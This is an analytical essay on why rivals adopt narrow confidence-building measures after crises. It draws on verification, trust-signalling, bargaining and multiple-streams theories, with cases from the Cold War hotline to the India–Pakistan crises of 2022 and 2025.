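An outside monitor can help if it reports only whether a state is complying. The American civilians in Sinai did this well. But both sides have to trust the monitor, and the CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq shows how a monitor can lose that trust.

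#### Technology with civilian uses

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies, several of them in more than one period, making 29 cases. They asked how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

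| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: good prospects, often with satellites alone | Warships and aircraft: limits checked by spies or by restricted inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections, but with few other secrets at risk | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

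Long-range missiles changed groups between the early 1960s and the early 1970s. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and nuclear weapons, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I more to better satellites than to this separation. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

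Between 1978 and 1989, the superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviet Union asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. The United States refused but could not work out how to prove that the shuttle was harmless. According to a 1984 report to Congress, inspections could in principle help but would expose too much about other military and civilian systems.

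Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group a "dead zone." The label rests on few failures, because the group contains only five cases, one of which is motor vehicles. The one major agreement in the group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to belong there too, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widely used. That forecast depends partly on whether engineers can build tools that check compliance with AI agreements without exposing the systems.

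For such technologies, they advise regulating behavior rather than capabilities. States can often see what a rival does even when they cannot see what it owns, which is why the Incidents at Sea Agreement could work without inspectors. But states can detect a violation only after it has happened, which is tolerable for a close pass at sea but much less so for an action that could do irreversible damage.

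### Distrust and the price of a signal

Even when the terms are fair, a state may not believe that its rival will keep them. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), reviewed by Slantchev, Andrew Kydd treats trust as a belief about the other side. A state cooperates only if that belief is strong enough.

Suppose a state is choosing whether to cooperate with a rival that may be acting in good or bad faith. A rival in good faith will cooperate, and one in bad faith will cheat. Let b be the gain from mutual cooperation, t the gain from cheating a cooperator and c the loss from being cheated. If both sides cheat, neither gains or loses. A state that believes its rival is in good faith with probability p expects pb − (1 − p)c from cooperating and pt from cheating. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if

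p ≥ c/(c + b − t).

This applies to a state that prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of its rival (b greater than t). A state with t greater than b will cheat regardless of what it believes.

The threshold depends heavily on how much a state stands to lose. Let b − t be 4. If a state would lose 1 by being cheated, as with a hotline that the other side fails to answer, it needs to be only 20 percent confident in its rival. If it would lose 36, as it might if it scrapped its missiles while the rival secretly kept its own, it needs to be 90 percent confident. Rivals who deeply distrust each other can therefore still sign narrow agreements in which each side risks little.

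#### What a signature reveals

Kydd's theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) gives a reason to doubt that small agreements build the trust needed for large ones. In this theory, a state can reassure its rival by doing something costly, as long as trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The rival learns nothing from a step that an untrustworthy state would take just as readily.

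Suppose a government is 50 percent sure that its rival is acting in good faith, and every rival in good faith would take a given step. The government learns more from seeing its rival take that step if fewer rivals in bad faith would take it too.

| Step the rival takes | Share of bad-faith rivals that would also take it | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A promise that costs nothing | 100 percent | 50 percent |
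| A cheap agreement with some small duties | 90 percent | 53 percent |
| A sacrifice that hurts | 10 percent | 91 percent |

In the earlier example, only the painful sacrifice gets the government past the 90 percent threshold. A promise that any government would readily sign shows very little about the one that signed it. Distrustful rivals can sign a hotline agreement after a crisis because they give up little by doing so, but for the same reason the agreement doesn't make them trust each other much more.

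A refusal would be more informative, because a rival looks bad when it turns down an agreement that requires almost nothing of it. How a state carries out an agreement can also be informative, if complying is to its disadvantage at the time. A government that promptly reports an embarrassing false alarm gives better evidence of good faith than one that has only signed an agreement to report. By that standard, Moscow's secrecy in 1983 was more informative than its signature in 1971, although Washington did not find out about it for years.

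Kydd's main case is Gorbachev, whose concessions on missiles and unilateral troop cuts would have undermined any plan to attack. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory and found that cooperative signals changed players' behavior in the direction it predicts. But those players were not risking a nuclear attack or worrying that the next Soviet leader might want something different. Some realists argue that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, in which case no signal a state could safely send would be enough.

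Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, discuss models in which public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap states in conflict. This is an argument for notification duties, which can give both sides the same account of what happened even if they don't reveal a rival's intentions.

### Hard bargaining over lasting deals

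The theories above mostly take the terms of a deal as given. Fearon points out that states first have to choose among many possible deals, and that this choice can delay agreement even when both sides trust that the deal would hold. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, states that care more about the future can sustain deeper treaties. Fearon agrees that caring about the future makes treaties easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes them harder to negotiate, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms when a treaty will last for decades.

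In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals. One state would get x a year from the deal it prefers and y from the other, and its rival would get 1 − x or 1 − y. Until one of them gives in, they lose m₁ and m₂ a year, and both discount the future at a rate r. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay in years is

(x − y) / (r[1 + m₁ + m₂ − (x − y)]).

Suppose the stake, x − y, is 1, each side loses 5 a year without a deal, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The expected delay is then one year, with a 63 percent chance of agreement within that time. If both governments take a longer view and the discount rate is 2 percent, the expected delay rises to five years. If the discount rate stays at 10 percent but the stake shrinks to 0.1 because the two deals are almost the same, the expected delay falls to about a month. Negotiators then have little reason to spend years arguing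 about who pays for which stretch of cable.

Fearon's main example is the early Cold War. President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production. In a June 1955 memo he called this America's greatest source of bargaining power, one that "should not be cheaply relinquished." Dulles knew the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to give in first. In SALT I, too, the two sides argued mainly about which missiles to count and how many each could keep, and fear of cheating was less of an obstacle.

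The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues more simply that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that monitoring is worth worrying about only once both sides are open to a deal. Sometimes there may be no deal that both sides want. But Israel gave up the Sinai passes and the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20, so a state can consider a capability critical and still give it up on the right terms. Fearon's model can explain why a state refuses for years and then accepts, although it is hard to tell a rival that will never agree from one that is holding out for better terms.

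Fearon acknowledges a weakness in the model, which is that it allows only two possible deals. If states can compromise between the two and each knows the other's limits, they should agree immediately. When they are unsure of those limits, some versions of the theory predict long delays and others do not. It is also hard to measure how much a government values the future, so nobody has tested the prediction thoroughly.

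### Domestic politics and uncertainty

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest matter because they make other governments uncertain. The book defines a state as most uncertain when it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival has strong reasons to cheat. A state that puts the chance at 10 or 90 percent is fairly confident, whether or not it is right.

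This uncertainty can lead to agreements in two ways. States that had been cooperating informally may hedge by writing down their commitments, with light monitoring such as exchanging reports. Rivals that had expected each other to cheat may take a risk on an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring. In statistical tests, Vaynman found that the effect of domestic upheaval on monitoring does depend on how the two states got along beforehand.

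Kydd's formula helps explain the second path. Suppose inspections in the missile deal would catch cheating early enough to cut the cheated side's loss from 36 to 4. The threshold then falls from 90 percent to 50 percent. A government that is only 10 percent confident in its rival still refuses. If a new leader raises its confidence to 50 percent, it will sign the deal with inspections but not the one without them. This is roughly what happened with the INF Treaty.

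Soviet leaders may have had similar doubts about the United States. In late 1986 their advisers were writing memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and Republican losses in that year's elections. Vaynman infers that the leaders must have wondered whether American policy was about to change, but admits that precise accounts are scarce.

The book's argument fits hotlines less well. Moscow and Washington were rivals in 1963, so if uncertainty had brought them together, they should have wanted strict monitoring, but the hotline agreement they signed had none. This is probably because there was nothing to cheat on, so the theory is more useful for agreements that restrict weapons than for ones that only improve communication.

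### What a crisis changes

Applied to a near-disaster, the theories give different predictions.

| Explanation | What a crisis can change | What it usually leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | It adds a benefit that both sides share, a lower risk of war | Which side a given limit would hurt more |
| Transparency and security | It makes a deal worth more to both sides | How easy the weapons are to hide, and what else inspectors would see |
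| Distrust | It raises the gain from cooperating, and may raise or lower trust | How much a state would lose if its rival cheated on a core advantage |
| Hard bargaining | It makes delay more expensive while the fear lasts | How long a treaty would bind and how much its terms matter |
| Domestic politics | Little, unless it brings down a leader or causes unrest | Officials' settled views of the rival |

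Most of these explanations imply that a crisis should help a little with deep agreements too, and none implies that it makes agreements narrower. Suppose the deal with gains of 10 and 7 would also reduce a danger both sides have just noticed, and that this is worth another 6 to each. The gains become 16 and 13, a ratio of 1.23, and the deal passes. In Kydd's formula, if the same kind of fear raises b − t from 4 to 12, the threshold for the missile deal falls from 90 percent to 75 percent.

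But 75 percent is still a lot of confidence to have in a country that has just put missiles in Cuba after assuring the United States that it would not. The crisis may have lowered American trust by more than it lowered the threshold. For the hotline, the threshold falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent, which almost any rival can meet. Leaders can also agree on a hotline while they are still frightened, but a missile treaty may take years to negotiate, and by then the fear has faded and waiting seems less dangerous.

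These obstacles to deeper deals would make agreements narrow after many crises even if the crises themselves did nothing to narrow them. They also explain why the superpowers signed a narrow agreement in 1971 without a crisis, since the obstacles were there in calm years too. The theories differ more over what should lead to a deep agreement. It would be better satellites or safer inspections according to Coe and Vaynman, a costly concession according to Kydd, and political upheaval in one of the governments according to Vaynman's book.

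The years after the Cuban missile crisis do not fit easily with the argument about upheaval. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, partly because of his handling of Cuba. The new Soviet leaders kept building missiles, and the superpowers did not agree on limits until 1972, by which time they could count each other's silos with satellites.

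## Whether ready-made proposals decide what follows a crisis

The obstacles to deep agreements explain why rivals settle for modest measures, but not why they choose one over another. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow could have agreed to announce missile tests or set rules for warships, as they did in the 1970s. They chose a hotline and a partial test ban, and drafts of both had been under discussion since before the crisis. Scholars of domestic policy have long argued that governments in a hurry adopt proposals that have already been prepared.

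### Solutions that wait for a problem

The idea goes back to *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972), which drew mainly on studies of universities. The paper describes organizations with vague goals, where people come and go and nobody fully understands how things get done. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision arrive there more or less independently. Each occasion is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution is somebody's product, "an answer actively looking for a question," so it may have existed for years before the problem it ends up solving.

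The American senators' plan for crisis centers looks a lot like this, since the centers that eventually opened mainly handled treaty messages.

Cohen and colleagues also simulated an organization with 10 decision makers, 10 choices and 20 problems over 20 periods. In each period, people put their energy into the choice closest to completion, and problems attach to the choice that looks closest too. The organization makes a choice once people have put in enough energy to deal with every problem attached to it. Suppose a choice has three problems that need 2.2 units of energy each, and people have put in 2.5 units, leaving them 4.1 units short. If two of the problems then move to another choice, the requirement falls to 2.2 units, and the organization decides at once with those two problems unsolved.

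*Recycling the Garbage Can* (Bendor, Moe and Shotts 2001) reran the simulation and found that its agents moved in lockstep, very unlike the loose streams in the theory. *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics* (Olsen 2001) replied that this approach was alien to the spirit of the work. That may be so, but it does not resolve the problem with the simulation, and the idea needs support from real decisions.

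The political scientist John Kingdon adapted the model to the U.S. federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He reduced the streams to three: problems are conditions that officials want to change, policies are the proposals that specialists work on, and politics includes elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period in which a problem has leaders' attention and they can adopt something new. In *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer offer a testable form of the core hypothesis, that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready to join, and a "policy entrepreneur" promotes the change.

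Attention can shift in a day, but proposals develop slowly as specialists criticize and recombine them in what Kingdon called the "policy primeval soup." The ideas that survive tend to look feasible, and officials expect them to be affordable and acceptable to the public. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most policy windows close before anyone can use them.

Kingdon studied one government making domestic policy, but an agreement between rivals needs policy windows in two governments at once and a text that suits both. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 shift on Myanmar, argues that windows in foreign policy vary in size and may be harder to exploit than the success stories suggest. Durant and Diehl (1989), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*, add that foreign policy proposals do not always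 evolve gradually, so Kingdon's account has to allow for sudden ones.

### How often disasters change policy

Researchers have applied Kingdon's framework widely but tested it much less. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, note that the framework is easy to pick up and that scholars can use it without testing hypotheses. Many studies examine only one or two of its three streams. By contrast, the study described in Policy & Politics' *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures* (2024) estimated the effect of all three statistically and used qualitative evidence to study policy windows and policy entrepreneurs.

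Researchers have more evidence about what happens after disasters. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls them focusing events, meaning harmful or potentially harmful events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The false alarm in Moscow in September 1983 does not fit this definition, because hardly anyone knew about it.

In a 2005 lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland listed six American earthquakes between 1925 and 1994 and found that each had triggered some change in policy. Only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, had a comparable influence on state policy. A large professional community pressed for a national earthquake program and got one in 1977. A windstorm program modeled on it came in 2004. Earthquakes also got more news coverage between disasters. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland counted *New York Times* stories from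 1990 to 2002. Of 345 stories about earthquakes, 210 were not prompted by a particular quake, compared with 13 of 376 about hurricanes.

This fits the idea that preparation matters, but other differences between earthquakes and hurricanes could explain it. Earthquakes strike without warning and have repeatedly hit the same state, and engineers can reduce the damage without the unpopular limits on land use that reducing hurricane damage calls for. A ready proposal also did not guarantee much money. Experts had long argued for preventing damage, yet from 1988 to mid-1996 the main federal program for doing so spent less than 2 percent of what the government spent on general disaster relief.

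In *After Disaster*, Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and finds that their effects on policy vary by type, but does not give an overall rate at which disasters change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, while the Three Mile Island accident had less concrete results because nuclear power was already so contentious.

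*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) used reports in which 85 countries scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. It compared the change in those scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the disasters of the earlier period. Improvement was reported by 63 countries, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan had disasters of similar severity by one of the study's measures, yet Chile's average score rose by 0.85 while Japan's barely changed. Governments may overstate their progress in such reports, and the study did not record which countries had proposals ready. Still, it is strong evidence that a disaster is not normally enough to produce reform.

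*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) comes closer to separating the effect of proposals from that of interests. It compared American states that had mass shootings with all other states. According to The Conversation's *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting*, the data covered more than 20,000 bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws. A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills in a state by 15 percent over the following year. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions doubled. The study found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on any laws enacted by Democratic legislatures. Shootings led legislators to introduce more bills, but the party in power had a lot of influence over which ones passed.

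### Proposals and outcomes across the cases

The table compares the agreements from 1963 to 1991 with two ambitious plans that failed, using the same questions for each. Some of the shocks were only loosely connected to what followed, so the times to signature do not measure how quickly governments responded.

| Outcome and earlier shock | Age of the proposal at the shock | Sponsor | Time from shock to signature | What the final text left out |
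|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan; Hiroshima, 1945 | About a year for the general idea; the detailed plan came later | United States | Never signed | Not applicable |
| General disarmament drafts; Cuba, 1962 | 6 to 7 months | Both governments, with rival drafts | Never signed | Not applicable |
| Hotline; Cuba, 1962 | 6 months for the American draft, at least 4 years for the idea | American officials, then both governments | 8 months | The disarmament programs around it |
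| Partial test ban; Cuba, 1962 | 2 months | United States and Britain | 9 months | Underground tests |
| Accidents Measures Agreement; Thule, 1968 | About 5 years for the general subject | Both governments | 3 years, 8 months | Patrol limits, joint systems, joint action against third countries |
| Incidents at Sea; *Walker*, 1967 | None; the American offer of talks came 10 or 11 months later | United States | 5 years | A minimum distance, most rules for submarines |
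| Sinai agreements; war of 1973 | 3 years for a partial withdrawal | Moshe Dayan, then Kissinger | 3 months for the first, 23 for the second | Nothing from Dayan's idea, which they exceeded |
| Risk reduction centers; autumn 1983 | About 1 year | American senators | 4 years | Crisis management, nuclear doctrine, joint staffing |
| INF Treaty; autumn 1983 | 2 years | Reagan | 4 years | Inspections at any time and place |
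| Chernobyl notification convention; 1986 | 15 months | The IAEA and its experts, then Australia | 5 months | A practical test for reporting, joint planning |
| Parallel nuclear cuts; coup of 1991 | No joint draft | Bush, then Gorbachev | 6 to 7 weeks to the first pledges; nothing signed | Any way to check them |

The quickest treaties all started from a recent government or IAEA text, except the first Sinai agreement, which two overextended armies urgently needed. The Incidents at Sea Agreement had no such text and took five years. But the risk reduction centers and the INF Treaty took four years even though both had been proposed before the crises of 1983.

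Who worked on a draft may matter more than how old it is. Moscow had proposed improved communications in its own disarmament draft before the Cuban crisis, and Soviet experts had helped write the guidelines behind the Chernobyl convention. By contrast, senators had proposed the centers even though their own government did not want them, and Moscow had refused Reagan's missile offer. The partial test ban is an exception, because Khrushchev accepted within a year a draft that his government had rejected.

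The cuts of 1991 were the fastest response and one of the largest. Bush could act without a prepared text because he did not need anyone else to sign an agreement. Hemesath (2025) argues more generally in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that Kingdon's framework assumes a worked-out proposal and so overlooks situations where officials know very little. August 1991 was probably such a situation, since American officials were not sure who would control the Soviet arsenal.

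### Some draft nearly always exists

Seven of the nine outcomes that governments reached had some earlier proposal behind them. This would be more informative if we knew how many proposals were available. Suppose officials could choose from 50 measures after a crisis, 40 of which already had drafts, and they adopted five, including four with drafts. Then 80 percent of the adopted measures would have been drafted beforehand, even though having a draft made no difference to a measure's chance of adoption, which was 10 percent either way.

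The term "proposal" is also easy to stretch. The hotline proposal dates from 1958, 1960 or 1962, depending on whether a suggestion, a magazine campaign or a treaty clause counts. Dayan's idea for Sinai was a line on a map that few people took seriously. The existing rules against collisions could count as a proposal for the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but by that standard almost every agreement had one. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to define a proposal before looking at what governments signed.

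### The Baruch Plan and the disarmament drafts of 1962

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. No country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first, work out controls afterward and keep its veto. The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

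Baruch's plan is a slightly awkward example of a ready-made proposal because American officials wrote it after Hiroshima. Two of the government's science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had recommended international control in September 1944, but they had not worked out how it would operate. The plan was detailed, drew worldwide attention and had the backing of the only country with nuclear weapons, but it failed because it would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own bomb program and admit inspectors while the United States still had its weapons.

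The disarmament drafts of 1962 are better evidence because they were complete before the crisis. The American draft would have cut major weapons by 30 percent in its three-year first stage. The Soviet draft would have eliminated foreign military bases and every missile and bomber able to deliver nuclear weapons in its first stage, although Moscow offered that September to let each side keep a few missiles for longer. The American plan would have put inspectors in the Soviet Union while both sides still had large forces. The Soviet plan would have dismantled much of the American position in Europe almost immediately.

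Both drafts included better communications between governments. After the Cuban crisis, the two sides adopted that part, as the hotline, and left the rest. The hotline and the weapons cuts had the same sponsors and appeared in the same documents before the same crisis, so neither the age of the drafts nor the power of their sponsors explains why only the hotline was adopted. Similarly, the American and British governments proposed both a full and a partial test ban on August 27, 1962, and only the partial ban became a treaty.

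The drafts for general disarmament were arguably never ready. Both were partly propaganda, and neither side had settled how inspections would work at thousands of military sites, while a teleprinter link needed only a few weeks of technical talks. The full test ban is harder to dismiss as unready, since experts had worked on its verification for four years and the two sides were arguing mainly about how to carry out inspections.

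### The PATRIOT Act and the absence of a rival

Prepared proposals can also be sweeping. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the US government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, cites it as an example of abrupt change with no real effort to learn from the event. Writing such a long law from scratch in that time would have been very difficult, and the Clinton administration had asked Congress for some similar powers in the mid-1990s. Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, finds that the policy changes after September 11 drew largely on ideas that predated the attacks, although there was some innovation in cockpit security.

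The Act is evidence against any claim that people in a crisis adopt only small measures. But Congress could pass it without the consent of a rival or of the people whose privacy it reduced, whereas Moscow could refuse any limit on its missiles. Congress did remove or soften some of what the administration wanted, for instance by requiring the government to charge or release detained immigrants within seven days and by setting expiry dates for several surveillance powers.

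Birkland warns that fast responses to a disaster often serve goals that people held beforehand and that may have little to do with it. An agreement between rivals can have the same fault. The risk reduction centers followed a year in which a false alarm might have led to war, but the 1987 agreement added no duty to report false alarms.

### What preparation decides

The cases are consistent with the idea that preparation influences which modest measure rivals adopt and how quickly, while their interests determine how much it can commit them to. After Chernobyl, governments turned existing guidelines into a convention within five months, but four weeks of argument did not persuade the United States to accept a duty to report weapons accidents. The hotline could have remained one clause in a stalled disarmament plan if nobody had thought to separate it.

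This reading needs some qualifications:

- **Preparation is not necessary.** The Incidents at Sea Agreement had no ready text and still changed how captains behaved.
- **The interests that limit an agreement are not only those of the rivals.** The Reagan administration removed more from the senators' plan for the centers than Moscow did.
- **Preparation also matters for deep agreements.** Critics of Reagan's 1981 missile offer suspected that he made it because Moscow would refuse. When Gorbachev's priorities changed, it supplied the central terms of the treaty.

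Preparation and interests are also hard to separate because people draft proposals they think their rivals might accept. An official who expects Moscow to reject inspectors may propose a hotline instead. The available drafts then tend to be modest, and a historian who finds that governments adopted one cannot tell whether the supply of drafts or the rivals' interests kept the agreement narrow.

A stronger claim is that the supply of drafts also determines depth, so that rivals would sign more demanding agreements if somebody prepared them well enough. Researchers could test this by listing the proposals in circulation before each crisis, including the forgotten ones, and scoring each for depth and completeness without knowing whether it was adopted. If detailed proposals for modest measures succeeded 40 percent of the time and vague ones 10 percent, while deep proposals almost always failed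 however detailed they were, that would support the weaker claim. If detail raised the success rate of deep proposals from 5 to 30 percent, the stronger claim would be much more plausible.

Archives could show whether officials dropped a measure because they disliked it or because they had no workable text ready before the opportunity passed. Most recorded reasons in these cases are objections to content, such as Kissinger's refusal to join Moscow against third countries. But this record is biased, because officials seldom write down why they rejected an idea that nobody had drafted.

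The most promising evidence for the stronger claim concerns preparation that changes what governments are willing to accept. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits an American community of experts with a key role in creating the shared idea and practice of nuclear arms control. Because no nuclear war had happened, leaders relied on the experts' theories and models to judge what one would be like and how to control it.

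Technical work can have a similar effect. In 1976 governments set up a group of scientists in Geneva to study how countries could detect underground tests by exchanging seismic data. The group ran trials for years before negotiations on a full ban began, and the monitoring system in the 1996 test ban treaty drew on its work. Better seismology in 1963 would have left fewer unexplained events to inspect, so Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had less to argue about, though Khrushchev might still have refused to let any inspectors in.

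## 1987–2025: Hotlines and notification rules in Asia

India and Pakistan have copied several of the Cold War agreements, and so have the United States and China. Both pairs have since had serious incidents, so they are a good test of whether hotlines and notification rules work when governments need them.

### India and Pakistan after Brasstacks

In November 1986 India began Brasstacks, an unusually large and long military exercise in the Rajasthan desert, near Pakistan. An Indian general said the deployment was only slightly larger than in earlier exercises, but an independent analyst disagreed, according to a news report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education. Pakistan moved its reserves toward the border, and by late January each army feared an attack by the other.

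In February 1987 India and Pakistan agreed to withdraw troops from one sector within 15 days. The Los Angeles Times' *India, Pakistan to Cut Forces on Border* reports that they also agreed to remove mines, close temporary airfields and lower the readiness of their navies. The agreement was fast and fairly demanding, but it only undid the buildup, and lasting rules took longer.

| Measure | Earlier shock | Main duty | What it leaves out |
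|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities, December 1988 | Brasstacks | Do not attack the other side's nuclear sites, and exchange lists of them every January 1 | An agreed definition of a nuclear facility |
| Military exercises, April 1991 | Brasstacks and a crisis over Kashmir in 1990 | Announce large exercises and keep them back from the border | Any cap on their size |
| Airspace, April 1991 | The same | Keep combat aircraft 10 kilometers from the other side's airspace | Clear rules for missiles |
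| Missile tests, October 2005 | Both countries' nuclear tests of May 1998 | Give three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Cruise missiles |
| Nuclear accidents, February 2007 | The same | Report dangerous accidents with nuclear weapons immediately | Accidents with other weapons |

The idea for the 1988 agreement predated Brasstacks. In December 1985, the leaders of India and Pakistan agreed orally not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, after rumors that India might bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor. The foreign secretaries signed the agreement on December 31, 1988, but according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the two countries did not ratify it until January 1991.

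The two governments have exchanged lists every year since 1992. According to *India, Pak exchange list of nuke sites*, the exchange on January 1, 2026, was the 35th in a row. It took place less than eight months after they had fired missiles at each other. Each government gives up little in the exchange because it decides what to list. In April 2025, by contrast, India suspended its part in a more valuable agreement, the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides rivers that Pakistani farms depend on and had survived several wars.

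The exercise rules are a more direct response to Brasstacks. Each side must announce exercises of two or more divisions, or of one division near the Line of Control, which separates the two armies in Kashmir (Pathania, *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan*, 2021). Pathania complains that the armies have often skipped these notices, but both examples, Brasstacks and a Pakistani exercise of 1989, predate the rule.

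The two nuclear agreements developed from an outline in a memorandum that India and Pakistan signed at Lahore in February 1999, prompted by their nuclear tests nine months earlier. That spring Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and the two countries fought a short war, so the agreements were not completed until relations improved.

The 2005 agreement does slightly more than require notice. Its text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs as *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, requires launch sites to be at least 40 kilometers from the border and planned impact areas at least 75 kilometers from it. The American–Soviet agreement of 1988 had no such limits. Pakistan also wanted notice of cruise missile tests, according to The National Interest's *How India's Misguided Missile Could Have Sparked a Nuclear War*, but India did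 not agree.

At the same meeting, AP reported, India handed over a draft on nuclear accidents. The two sides signed an agreement 16 months later, and much of its language resembled that of earlier agreements. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, commits each side to maintain its safeguards "as it deems necessary," the same words Washington and Moscow used in 1971. Its threshold for reporting a radiation release closely follows the one adopted after Chernobyl.

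### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of March 9, 2022, an Indian cruise missile crashed near the small city of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometers inside Pakistan. It was apparently unarmed and flew for less than seven minutes. Pakistan's military told the press about it the next day. According to APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications*, India acknowledged on March 11 that the missile was its own and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance.

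The two armies had a hotline, on which their directors general of military operations had held routine calls on Tuesdays since 1990. In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, the political scientist Christopher Clary cites several press accounts that India did not use the hotline. India did take the sensible precaution of shutting down missile systems to prevent further launches, according to the Atlantic Council, but Pakistan could not see this.

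The existing agreements barely covered the accident. The 2005 agreement applies to planned tests of ballistic missiles, and the 2007 agreement applies to nuclear weapons. Clary argues that India broke the 1991 airspace agreement, which requires a country to investigate an inadvertent violation promptly and inform the other air force of the results "without delay." But that agreement mainly covers military aircraft, and India could have replied that it had no results to report until the investigation ended.

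Clary suggests two reasons for the silence. India may have hoped that Pakistan would not notice the missile or find its debris, or it may not have known where the missile had gone. In addition, the hotline connected the two armies, but the officers responsible for the missile were in the air force. Whatever the reason, India had the same incentive to keep quiet as the Soviet Union after its 1983 false alarm.

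Accounts differ on how dangerous the episode was. The Atlantic Council writes that Pakistan nearly retaliated and that the two countries came very close to full-scale war. Clary reports that Pakistan considered and perhaps prepared a response, but decided against it after finding no meaningful damage. A ceasefire was holding along the Line of Control at the time. The same accident could easily have escalated during the fighting of February 2019, when India was reportedly threatening a missile attack.

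In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell*, O'Donnell suggested closing the gap by exchanging letters to extend the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles and adding a duty to report accidental launches immediately. Two years later, neither government had done so. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) gives several reasons. The accident had not frightened either government enough. India had dismissed the officers responsible and could describe the problem as fixed, while a new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism. India also regards its cruise missiles as conventional and did not want an agreement that grouped them with nuclear missiles.

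This case shows that a ready-made proposal is not always enough to produce an agreement. The text would have been short and required little of either side, and Pakistan had backed the idea for 17 years.

### The army hotline in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Over four days, the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), this was the most serious military crisis between them in decades, though fewer than 200 people appear to have died.

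Reports conflict on whether the hotline worked at the start. Jacob (2025) writes in *How India, Pak Arrived At A Truce* that the Indian director general, Rajiv Ghai, called his Pakistani counterpart at 1:30 a.m. on May 7 to say that India had hit terrorist infrastructure. The Independent describes a conversation on May 10 as their first direct contact since the fighting began. Ghai's account may reconcile the two. He told reporters that he had tried to reach his counterpart on May 7 and that Pakistan had brusquely turned him down.

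The hotline was useful at the end. Sehgal, Saifi and colleagues report in *How India and Pakistan agreed to an uneasy truce* that the ceasefire followed a hotline message from the Pakistani side on the afternoon of May 10. The two officers agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. and to talk again two days later.

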